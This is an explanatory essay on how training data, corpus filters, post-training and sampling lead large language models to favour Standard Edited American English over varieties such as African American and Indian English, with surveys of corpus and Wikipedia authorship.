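# Linguistic bias in large language models: how training on a narrow range of English shapes generated text

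## What Standard Edited American English is and how a model comes to write it

Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *AI systems are built on English*, puts the number of English speakers at about 1.5 billion, and fewer than a quarter of them live in the United States. But chatbots tend to answer all of them in roughly the English of an American newspaper. Linguistic bias here means that a model favours some forms of a language over others, both in the text it produces and in how well it handles what people write to it.

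Suppose a user writes, "My manager be changing my shifts and she don't never tell nobody. What can I say to her?" A typical reply would begin, "It sounds frustrating that your manager often changes your shifts and never tells anyone." The reply is polite and probably useful, but its grammar differs from the user's in three ways.

| In the message | In the reply | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| be changing | often changes | a verb form for recurring events, against an adverb |
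| she don't | tells | no ending on the verb, against a final -s |
| don't never tell nobody | never tells anyone | three negative words, against one |

This exchange is invented, but researchers have measured the behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test in which six models received the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", from a real tweet, and two possible continuations. Five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar default in replies to eight varieties of English from around the world.

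### Varieties and registers

Linguists use *variety* for any form of a language that belongs to a region or group. The term is a neutral substitute for "dialect", which many people think implies lower status. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, define a dialect by its grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, which also define a language. The two differ in political standing. Indian English, Scottish English and African American English (AAE), which many African Americans use, are all varieties. So is Standard American English (SAE), the prestige variety of the United States, spoken or written.

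A *register* is a way of writing that belongs to a situation, such as a contract, an encyclopedia article or a text to a friend. One person moves between registers all day without changing variety. Register and variety are easy to confuse because prestige varieties are so often used in formal registers. Harvey and colleagues found this confusion in a set of paired tweets that earlier researchers had used to look for dialect bias. Crowdworkers had rewritten AAE tweets in SAE, following instructions to spell out acronyms, repair punctuation and delete emoticons. One rewrite changed "ppl say 'that's funny'" to "people say 'that is funny'", which alters the formality but not the dialect. In over 10% of cases, the original also contained more swear words than the rewrite. A model that treats the two tweets in such a pair differently may be reacting to the register.

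Standard Edited American English (SEAE) is the written, copy-edited form of American English that US newspapers, textbooks and reference works print. It combines a variety of English with a family of registers. People who grew up reading it rarely notice its features. The list of Standard American English features that Fleisig and colleagues gave their annotators includes the -s in "he swims", the obligatory "is" in "the dog is barking", the single negative in "I don't want any" and the singular verb in "the staff is taking the day off", where a British writer might choose the plural. Copy editors add American spelling, full punctuation and a house style.

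### Two rules of African American English

A language variety is rule-governed if its speakers consistently accept some sentences and reject others, in a pattern that a linguist can write down. *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* rebuts many outsiders' belief that AAE is standard English plus slang and errors. Two constructions show why that belief is wrong.

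The first is habitual "be". One example in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures' *Uses of the habitual marker* is "She be telling people she eight". The "be" before "telling" marks a recurring action: she generally tells people this, though perhaps not at this moment. AAE allows speakers to omit "is" between "she" and "eight". Habitual "be" would be wrong there if the speaker only meant her present age, since being eight is not a repeated action. Someone imitating AAE by changing every "is" to "be" would therefore make mistakes that a native speaker would catch. SAE has no separate verb form for habitual actions and relies on the simple present or on adverbs like "always". Some other varieties of English also use habitual "be". eWAVE's *90 Invariant be as habitual marker*, an entry in an online atlas of English varieties, records the form in 18 of 77 varieties, though it is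 extremely rare in eight of them.

Negative concord is the use of several negative words to express one negation. "I ain't doing no dishes" means the same as "I'm not doing any dishes". The rule resembles agreement in that words like "any" and "ever" take their negative forms once the verb is negative. Speakers don't count the negatives, so the schoolroom objection that two negatives make a positive doesn't apply. "I don't never have no problems" has three negative words, and adding a fourth would not make it positive. Speakers in southern England, Scotland and Appalachia follow versions of the same rule.

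Most Americans who would never write negative concord still understand it, but they often misread habitual "be". A reply telling the user above "your manager is changing your shifts" would have missed the complaint that this keeps happening.

Indian English has its own regularities. In SAE, the tag at the end of a question must match the verb before it ("You are going tomorrow, aren't you?"), while Indian English can use one fixed tag, as French does: "You are going tomorrow, isn't it?" Indian English also extends the -ing form to verbs of possession and knowing, as in "Mohan is having two houses". Rodriguez Louro also cites "prepone", the opposite of "postpone", as a word that SAE lacks.

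Linguists settled their view of such cases long before chatbots existed. In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, recognized the variety spoken by many of its African American students and resolved to take it into account in teaching Standard English. The decision was widely ridiculed. In response, Rickford (1997) drafted the *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, which called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". Linguists at the society's annual meeting approved it unanimously, according to *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, an account in Discover by one of those present.

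### Standard language ideology

If every variety has a grammar, something else must explain why one of them has higher standing. In 1979 the linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein defined language ideologies as beliefs about language that its users hold to rationalize or justify how they perceive its structure and use. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) starts from that definition and treats *standard language ideology* as the most common case. This is the belief that one variety is inherently more correct than the rest, which then count as deviations. Rosina Lippi-Green, quoted in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026), described the language this ideology favors as "an abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language". According to Ugwuanyi, James and Lesley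 Milroy held that standardization is driven by political and economic interests and is not a natural development of the language.

Lippi-Green's word "spoken" matters because SEAE does exist as text. Linguists doubt that any real community speaks the standard, since everyone's speech varies. But models learn from text, which gives them millions of examples of SEAE.

The belief also has effects outside computing. Rodriguez Louro describes how the linguist John Baugh telephoned landlords about advertised housing. He got several inspections when he used a mainstream accent and none when he used an African American or Latino accent. Harvey and colleagues cite the Louisiana case of Warren Demesme, who asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". A justice on the state's supreme court interpreted this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and therefore not a clear request for counsel.

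A shared written standard can still be useful, for example in manuals and statutes. People can value it for that use without accepting the ideology, which is the belief that it is better English.

The dispute over standing also explains why studies use so many names for the same varieties. The 1997 resolution lists "Ebonics", "African American Vernacular English" (AAVE) and "Vernacular Black English". According to the Conference on College Composition and Communication, the psychologist Robert Williams coined "Ebonics" in 1973 for the languages that Africans created in several countries under colonization and enslavement. "Vernacular" refers to everyday speech, so it seems to exclude the same speakers' sermons and lectures. "African American Language" (AAL), the term in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), avoids classing the variety as a lesser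 kind of English. For the standard variety, some writers put "standard" in quotation marks, and others prefer "Mainstream American English" or "White Mainstream English", which name the people whose speech it resembles. The labels reflect different political views and draw slightly different boundaries, but the studies' findings mostly concern the same features.

### From text to probabilities

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns from a *corpus*, a very large collection of text mostly from the web. The model processes this text in units called *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability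 the model gave that token.

Consider what this penalty does to a minority form. Say that in some context writers choose form A 75% of the time and form B 25% of the time. If the model gives A the probability q, its average penalty is

−0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q).

This comes to 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.655 at q = 0.9, and is lowest, at 0.562, when q is 0.75. The model does best by matching the shares in its data, so pretraining of this kind gives no extra reward for exaggerating the majority form.

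The phrase "in some context" matters because a model predicts from the words already on the page. The relevant shares are therefore those in similar passages, and an AAE opening should make AAE more likely. SEAE may dominate the corpus as a whole and still be the less probable way to continue "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of the six models continued in SEAE anyway, which suggests that something besides overall shares affects the output, although the training data may also have contained too few AAE passages to learn from. All six models had already been through the second stage, so the result cannot show whether that stage or a shortage of AAE passages was responsible.

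That second stage is *post-training*, in which developers train the model further on example answers and on people's judgments of which answer is better. They commonly use those judgments to train a separate *reward model* that scores answers, then tune the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Because the goal is now approval, matching how often each form appears in the corpus is no longer enough. If judges even slightly prefer formal, copy-edited answers, tuning can push a form with a 75% share in the corpus far above 75% in the chatbot's answers.

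Developers also make choices before either stage, using *quality filters*, which are rules or classifiers that select documents for the corpus. Ugwuanyi argues that ideology enters at every point from the selection and filtering of text to the alignment of the finished model. The argument is plausible, but Ugwuanyi bases it on a reading of other people's studies and does not measure how much each point contributes.

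### Sampling

A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to choose words. In plain sampling, the program draws each token at random according to its probability, so form A appears 75% of the time. Most systems let the developer set a *temperature*, T, which changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that they sum to 1 again. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The squares of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.5625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.625, so form A's probability rises to 0.5625 / 0.625, or 90%. In *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most probable token, so form B never appears.

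| Procedure | Form A | Form B | Ten choices in a row all fall on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 75% | 25% | 5.6% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 34.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is calculated as if the ten choices were independent and equally lopsided. In practice, each standard form tends to make the next more likely, because the model's earlier words become part of its context. The figures for the first two rows therefore probably understate how uniform a finished paragraph will be. A quarter of the data can be missing from the output as a result, even though no one decided to exclude it.

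### The causal claim, and the harms at stake

A simple explanation is that a narrow group of people wrote most of the training text in their own English, the model learned the proportions of the varieties in that text, and the chatbot now writes as they do. Rodriguez Louro comes close to this view. She estimates that 90% of the training data for current systems comes from English, says that this English is primarily mainstream American, and concludes that models produce a single version of the language.

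The demographic explanation is weakest in its assumption that authors publish in the variety they speak. A Nigerian contributor to an American reference work, or an AAE speaker on the staff of a newspaper, will usually produce SEAE because the genre and the copy editor require it. A far more diverse set of authors might therefore change the model's output very little. If demographics are responsible, changing the authors should change what the model writes even when the genre stays the same. If filters are responsible, the raw web should contain noticeably more variation than the filtered corpus. If post-training is responsible, the pretrained model should continue an AAE message in AAE, while its tuned version should not. These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies, since recruiting new authors does little about a filter that discards their work.

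Researchers sort the resulting harms into three kinds. A *representational harm* occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a social group or fails to recognize that the group exists. An *allocational harm* occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. For example, a résumé scanner might mark down applications written in Indian English. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others.

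Harvey and colleagues found a small example of the third in Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. When they typed "is this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's product page, Rufus gave the fabric and care instructions. When they typed "this here jacket machine washable?", an AAE version from a rule-based conversion tool, Rufus returned links to other jackets.

These kinds of harm can overlap. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists all three separately, but *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* treats the model as a resource, so that poor understanding of AAL becomes an unfair allocation. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also counts extra effort as a quality-of-service harm. By that definition, a shopper who has to retype the question in SAE to get the washing instructions has still been harmed.

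## Who wrote the classic corpora and Wikipedia

The demographic explanation of chatbots' English starts from the people who wrote the training text, but nobody knows who wrote most of it. A web crawler stores a page's address and words, and few pages state the author's age, race or home town. Arguments about authorship therefore rely on a few collections with documented origins.

### From the Brown Corpus to WebText

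In the early 1960s, W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kučera of Brown University set out to sample American English for analysis by computer. Their Brown Corpus contains about a million words, in 500 extracts of roughly 2,000 words each, from prose first published in the United States in 1961. The extracts include newspaper reports, government documents, scholarly articles and westerns. As far as the compilers could tell, every author was a native speaker of American English. They left out plays, which imitate speech, and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. Those exclusions made sense for a study of written prose, but they reduced the amount of dialogue in the corpus, and dialogue was one of the few places where a publisher in 1961 would have printed nonstandard grammar such as "she don't never tell nobody".

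The Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (1993), is narrower. Its best-known part is about a million words from 2,499 Wall Street Journal stories from 1989. Annotators marked the grammatical structure of every sentence, and for two decades researchers trained and tested English parsers (programs that work out sentence structure) on the result. The stories all follow one newspaper's house style, so they are SEAE almost by definition, regardless of who reported them.

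Zhu and colleagues assembled BookCorpus for *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015) by downloading 11,038 free e-books by unpublished authors. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Bandy and Vincent traced the books to Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and found only 7,185 distinct titles, with a heavy skew towards romance. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus. Self-published novels may not be copy-edited and include a lot of dialogue, so the corpus probably contains more nonstandard grammar than the Wall Street Journal does. The novelists themselves are harder to describe, because a pen name reveals little about the person using it.

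OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2, which Radford and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They wanted web pages that people had found worth reading, so they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). They kept slightly over 8 million documents from 45 million links.

Reddit users mostly chose the pages in WebText rather than writing them. A Pew Research Center survey in 2016 found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, but the people who wrote the pages may differ from them in age and sex. OpenAI's list of the most frequent sites includes the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC and the Guardian. When a Reddit user posts a popular link to a BBC report, for example, the corpus gains copy-edited British prose by a professional reporter.

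### Who edits Wikipedia

English Wikipedia is the only large source in these early training mixtures whose authors have answered surveys. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) puts its size at around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words. Across all languages, more than 600,000 account holders had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days, and 45% of them, or roughly 270,000, contributed to the English edition. Bots make nearly 40% of edits on the site, but they mostly do maintenance such as repairing links, so their share of the English prose is probably much smaller.

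The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has surveyed active editors every two years since 2020. It collected the data for its 2024 report in March and April of that year, according to its *Community Insights* page. Wiki Education, a separate nonprofit that brings university classes into Wikipedia editing, gives the main figures in *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Worldwide, 80% of editors identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. The total exceeds 100% because people could choose more than one category. In the United States, women's share is around 16–18%.

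The racial gaps among US editors are wider:

| Group | Share of US editors | Share of US population | Editors for every 100 expected from population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 3% | 14.2% | 21 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 3.2% | 19.5% | 16 |
| White | 80.3% | 71% | 113 |

The first two rows are less precise than they look. *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (Wiki Education, 2021) notes that the Foundation first asked US editors about race for its 2021 report. *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors*, also from Wiki Education, cites a different survey round, in which 1.1% of US editors were Black, against 11.6% of the population. The editor figures from the two rounds differ by a factor of almost three. The population figures also differ by more than the country could plausibly have changed between surveys, so the two comparisons probably define the group differently and are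 not good evidence of a trend. Black editors were scarce in both rounds.

Who chooses to answer a survey also affects the results. In *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (2013), Hill and Shaw corrected for this in a large opt-in survey of readers and editors from 2008. Women made up 39.9% of the US readers who answered it, but 49.0% of US readers in a nationally representative Pew survey, so women who read Wikipedia were evidently less willing than men to respond. If women who edit were equally reluctant, their share of US editors rises from 17.8% to 22.7%, and their share of editors worldwide from 12.7% to 16.1%. The worldwide figure also assumes that people elsewhere respond as Americans do.

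The Foundation now emails a sample of active editors, so the size of that correction may not apply to 2024, but an error in the same direction would still leave men a large majority. An earlier survey, *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018), had 3,734 respondents across Wikimedia projects, but the Foundation did not weight their answers to match known demographics. The 2026 survey went out on 16 April 2026, according to the *Community Insights 2026* task page, which did not yet give any results.

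Surveys of this kind count people, but a model is trained on the text those people write. In *WP:Clubhouse?* (2011), Lam and colleagues found that women were 16% of the editors who joined in 2009 and stated a gender, but made only 9% of that group's edits. If the pattern persists, women's share of the text is lower than their share of the editors.

Editors' countries are harder to determine. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, looked up the most active editors of sampled articles, yielding 800 article-editor pairs. In 67.9% of these pairs, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. In 14.2%, the editor publicly identified as female. That is close to the Foundation's 14%, but the agreement may be partly luck, since many editors never state their gender publicly. Half of the 80 English articles were on controversial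 topics, which may attract unusual editors. The regional grouping also follows wealth more than language. It includes Japan and leaves out India and Nigeria, so it cannot show what fraction of English Wikipedia's editors are American.

*Filling in the Blanks* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, sums up earlier work by describing Wikipedia editors as mostly young, well-educated Western men. Students made up 47.7% of editors in the 2008 survey, or 40.3% after Hill and Shaw's correction. The Wikimedia Foundation found in 2018 that 85% of contributors had some education beyond secondary school. Schooling may affect editors' grammar more than age or gender does, because most people learn to write a standard variety at school. An encyclopedia whose editors were all graduates would probably be in standard English even if they came equally from every country and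 race.

### How much Wikipedia GPT-3 saw

Wikipedia's share of training text has varied widely. Google trained BERT, an influential 2018 model, on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of BookCorpus, so Wikipedia supplied about three-quarters of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes the much broader mixture that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The largest source was a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

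| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Share of training mix | Published number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2, an expanded WebText | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

The developers sampled Wikipedia more heavily than Common Crawl relative to the size of each source. Training on 300 billion tokens covered Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half (0.44) of the 410 billion tokens in the filtered Common Crawl. The average Wikipedia token therefore came up nearly eight times as often as the average Common Crawl token. Wikipedia made up about 3% of the training mix and Common Crawl about 60%.

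This extra weight raised Wikipedia from 0.6% of the available tokens to 3% of the mix. Common Crawl still supplied twenty times as much of GPT-3's training text. If every Wikipedia article had been written in AAE, the direct change would have been limited to that 3%. Nearly all of that text would have been encyclopedic, and a model that predicts from context would have applied much of what it learned there to encyclopedic passages. The surveys of Wikipedia editors therefore describe the people who wrote a small part of GPT-3's data. Wikipedia also had an indirect influence, because developers used it as an example of good text when they filtered web pages.

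These weights describe older models. OpenAI withheld the composition of GPT-4's training data in 2023, and nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for its later flagship models.

### Experiments on age and gender

Two early experiments came close to testing whether changing the authors matters when the genre stays the same. Both used programs that analyse sentences rather than models that generate them.

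In *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* (2015), Hovy and Søgaard tested part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They suspected that the taggers would work better on older people's writing, because many English ones were trained on the Wall Street Journal and many German ones on the Frankfurter Rundschau, newspapers whose average readers were 55 and 47 years old. Using customer reviews from Trustpilot, where many users give their age, they compared reviewers under 35 with reviewers over 45, controlling for gender and region. In both languages the taggers were more accurate on the older group's reviews, and differences in vocabulary did not fully explain the gap.

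The result shows that a tool can favour one age group without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about who wrote the articles. The figures of 55 and 47 are for the newspapers' readers, and the journalists may have been younger. The annotated articles were also more than 20 years old by then. Reviewers over 45 had learned to write closer to the time of those articles than younger reviewers had, so the taggers may have favoured them because of the age of the text, regardless of who wrote it.

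Garimella and colleagues compared men's and women's writing within a single newspaper in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck* (2019). They added each author's gender to the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, then trained taggers and parsers on different mixtures of men's and women's articles. The programs handled women's articles about equally well whichever mixture they were trained on. They handled men's articles best when men had written much of the training data, and the "luck" in the title refers to the fact that men wrote much of the Treebank.

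Some trace of the author therefore survives even strict copy editing, but it is a difference in how often men and women use constructions that SEAE permits. Nothing in the experiment suggests that having more women on the Journal's staff would have put habitual "be" or negative concord into the newspaper.

### Bender and colleagues on whose text the web holds

In the best-known argument about authorship, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues said that even a crawl of the whole web does not represent humanity, because people drop out at several steps before a crawler collects any text. Developers had often assumed that such a crawl must be representative because it is so large.

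Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries, and some groups of users contribute much more than others to the sites that developers favour. As evidence, the authors cited the Pew figures for Reddit and surveys in which women made up 8.8–15% of Wikipedia editors. Harassment also drives some people off the large platforms, and moderation can make this worse when it suspends the accounts of people who receive threats but not those of people who send them. People who leave may write elsewhere, for example on blogs by older people about ageism, but few sites link to these blogs, so a crawler that follows links is less likely to reach them. Finally, developers filter the text they collect. Each step excludes marginalized people at a higher rate, and the authors concluded that the remaining text overrepresents dominant viewpoints, including racist and misogynistic ones.

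The argument succeeds as an objection to the idea that size guarantees diversity, since adding pages from the same contributors cannot supply the people who are missing. Its evidence is uneven, though. The figures for Reddit and Wikipedia cover only two sites, and the Reddit figures describe the people who chose WebText's pages more than the people who wrote them. The argument also mainly concerns viewpoints. If few women write about harassment, a model will see few accounts of it from women, and no copy editor can supply them. Including a missing group might not add its grammar to the corpus, however, because its members might not use that grammar in writing.

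### Authors, varieties and topics

People change how they speak according to who is listening. Rickford and McNair-Knox measured this in *Addressee- and Topic-Influenced Style Shift* (1994), using interviews with a Black teenager in California they called Foxy Boston. With a Black interviewer she knew, she left out "is" and "are" in 70% of the places where AAE allows it, compared with 40% with a white interviewer she did not know. Her omission of the -s in forms like "she tells" fell from 73% to 36%. The interviewers differed in both race and familiarity, so the study cannot separate the two effects. A corpus containing both transcripts would include two quite different distributions of grammar from the same speaker.

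Writing for an encyclopedia pushes people much further toward standard English. They have time to revise, their readers are strangers, they know how an encyclopedia usually sounds, and anyone can correct what they write. If a Black editor wrote "the senator don't support no new taxes" in an article, another volunteer would probably standardize it within days. The editor knows this and is unlikely to write it. Raising the share of Black editors from 3% to 14.2% could therefore change a good deal about Wikipedia and still add almost no AAE.

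Wikipedia's Manual of Style gives no national variety of English preference over the others. Each article should use one variety, and editors should not switch between British and American spelling without good reason. An article with strong ties to an English-speaking country should use that country's English, so an article on Mumbai follows Indian usage. But the manual requires formal English and rules out colloquial English. An Indian editor can write "colour" and "organisation", but other editors would change "Mohan is having two houses". The manual also favours words that all readers share, such as "glasses" over the British "spectacles" and the American "eyeglasses".

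Race and nationality therefore affect the text differently. Britain and India have their own edited standards, which Wikipedia accepts, so editors from those countries can visibly affect spelling and vocabulary. AAE has long appeared in fiction, song and poetry, but US newspapers and reference works have no edited form of it for editors to follow. The demographic explanation is more plausible for American spelling than for the absence of AAE grammar.

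Which topics Wikipedia covers is a separate matter from who writes it, although discussions of its bias often confuse the two. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of Wikipedia research, cites findings that women and people of color are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. That gap can change without much change in who the editors are or any change in the grammar they use. Wiki Education reports that biographies of women rose from less than 16% of English Wikipedia's biographies to 20% in about ten years, thanks to a dedicated group of volunteers. Women's share of US editors has shown no statistically significant change in recent years.

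On Wikipedia, an article's topic helps determine which variety of English it uses. Under the rule on national ties, an article about Mumbai should follow Indian usage and one about Chicago American usage, whatever the editor's nationality. More articles about India would therefore add Indian spelling and vocabulary to the training data, but more Indian editors writing about American films would add very little.

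Wiki Education's courses could help test whether a change in authorship changes Wikipedia's English. In 2024, 58% of participants were women and 14.9% were Black, both far higher shares than among existing editors. By Wiki Education's count in 2021, its students made up 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. They have written new articles on subjects such as Black masculinity in American media, and a researcher could compare the grammar of their articles with that of other editors' articles on similar subjects. If the grammar matches, a large change in authorship will have changed what the encyclopedia covers but not its English.

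## The filters that choose which web pages a model learns from

Developers filter out most web text before training a language model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several published filters on a random sample of Common Crawl. The filters used to build DCLM-Baseline, a large open corpus, kept 2.1% of the tokens. A filter that only removed other languages kept 28.2%, so the other DCLM-Baseline filters removed more than nine-tenths of the English text. If the discarded English is less standard than the rest, filters could affect a model's output more than who writes on the web does.

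### From a crawl to a corpus

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. C4 is a convenient example because Dodge, Sap and colleagues released versions from three stages of filtering in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

A small program first estimates the probability that a page is in English, and C4 includes only pages that score at least 0.99. Simple rules then delete every line that does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and discard pages with fewer than five sentences. Finally, a blocklist of obscenities, slurs and sexual terms removes any page that contains even one of them.

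| Stage of C4 | Pages (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as English | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| After the other rules | 395 | 198 |
| After the blocklist | 365 | 156 |

The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of their tokens. The pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as the ones it kept, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

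The earlier rules removed far more, about 86% of the tokens. The punctuation rule could remove a good deal of AAE even though it doesn't test for grammar, because much written AAE is in text messages, chat posts and song lyrics, which people seldom end with a full stop. Dodge and colleagues compared varieties only before and after the blocklist, so the effect of the earlier rules on each variety is unknown.

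Developers of later corpora also use classifiers, small models that score each page. A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. A quality classifier learns to distinguish text that developers consider good from a random sample of web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit as the good examples. Developers then keep the highest-scoring pages, or sample pages so that those with higher scores are more likely to be included.

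Quality classifiers usually remove much more text than blocklists or toxicity classifiers. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions people listed in Wikidata, and counted the mentions each filter removed. C4's blocklist removed 1.6–4.2%, depending on the gender and origin of the people mentioned. Each of three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. A quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia removed 11–17%, and one modelled on Reddit-linked pages removed 33–45%. The blocklist removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, while the quality classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of men.

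The same study surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones disclose less than earlier ones. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models did not describe any filter for harmful text. Research on filters therefore relies on open corpora and replicas of the few commercial filters that developers have described.

### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's blocklist was originally made to keep crude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, not to filter whole documents. A page on sexual health or a court ruling can easily contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

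To compare varieties of English, they used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using each tweet's location and census figures on race. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is in AAE, "Hispanic-aligned" English, "White-aligned" English or a residual category, and they assigned each page to the most probable category. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled AAE and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned pages, compared with 6.2% of the White-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest.

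Some of this gap may come from how the classifier identifies AAE. The blocklist includes a spelling of the n-word that is common in AAE tweets and in rap lyrics. If that spelling also makes the classifier more likely to label a page as AAE, the classifier is partly selecting for pages that contain listed words. The rate for pages with AAE grammar but none of this vocabulary could be much lower than 42%.

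The blocklist also explains less of AAE's scarcity than readers might infer from the 42% figure. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same classifier and found about 447,000 AAE pages before the blocklist and 281,000 after it, a loss of 37%. AAE's share of the corpus fell from 0.11% to 0.07%, so C4 would have been almost entirely in other varieties even without the blocklist.

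The blocklist changed which AAE features remained. Deas and colleagues detected omission of "is" and "are", as in "he running", more often than any other feature in the unfiltered pages, but far less often after filtering. A model trained on C4 would therefore learn from a somewhat distorted version of AAE grammar, as well as from less of it.

Newer research on this blocklist examines whom a text is about rather than which variety of English it uses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) analyses sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's list accounted for 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, and for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text, although the researchers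 had oversampled cases on which the automated systems disagreed. A toxicity classifier had flagged one sentence that only described how doctors examine warts.

### GPT-3's quality filter and high-school newspapers

OpenAI described GPT-3's quality filter but did not release it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a replica from the description. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weights for words and short phrases, on two groups of text, each containing 240 million words. The examples of good text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from Reddit. The other examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. The replica identified the correct group for new documents about 92% of the time.

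That accuracy does not measure whether the preferred text is better. The classifier scores how closely a page resembles the reference collections, so any difference between those collections and the general web, including topic and length, can affect the score.

To get text of one kind from many different places, Gururangan and colleagues then collected 910,000 school newspaper articles that 1,410 US high schools had published between 2010 and 2019. For 968 of these schools, they used a regression to compare the average quality score with census and school data. The regression estimates the association of each factor with the score while holding the others constant.

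| Difference between schools | Associated rise in average score |
|---|---|
| County's urban population share 14 percentage points higher | 1 point |
| Share of local adults with degrees 17 percentage points higher | 1 point |
| Local home values twice as high | 1 point |
| Four times as many students | about 1 point |
| Public instead of private | 1.5 points |

Each difference is modest, but they often occur together. Suppose one public school is in an entirely urban county and another is in an entirely rural one. The urban school has four times as many students, homes in its area cost four times as much, and 60% of adults there have degrees, compared with 20% in the rural school's area. The regression would put the urban school's newspaper about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale. However, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

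Topic had much larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. So a student who reviewed the cafeteria in the first person would have scored badly at any school. Part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what their newspapers cover.

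The researchers also compared the scores with three other standards of quality:

- Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. The test used 17,600 articles and did not find a statistically significant difference.
- Among 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for nonnative speakers, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (r = 0.12). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to include personal experiences.
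- Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction, and lower even than self-published novels from BookCorpus.

These tests show that the filter's scores are a poor measure of truth or literary merit, though OpenAI did not build it to measure either. A propaganda site that imitates newspaper prose will score well because the filter only compares wording.

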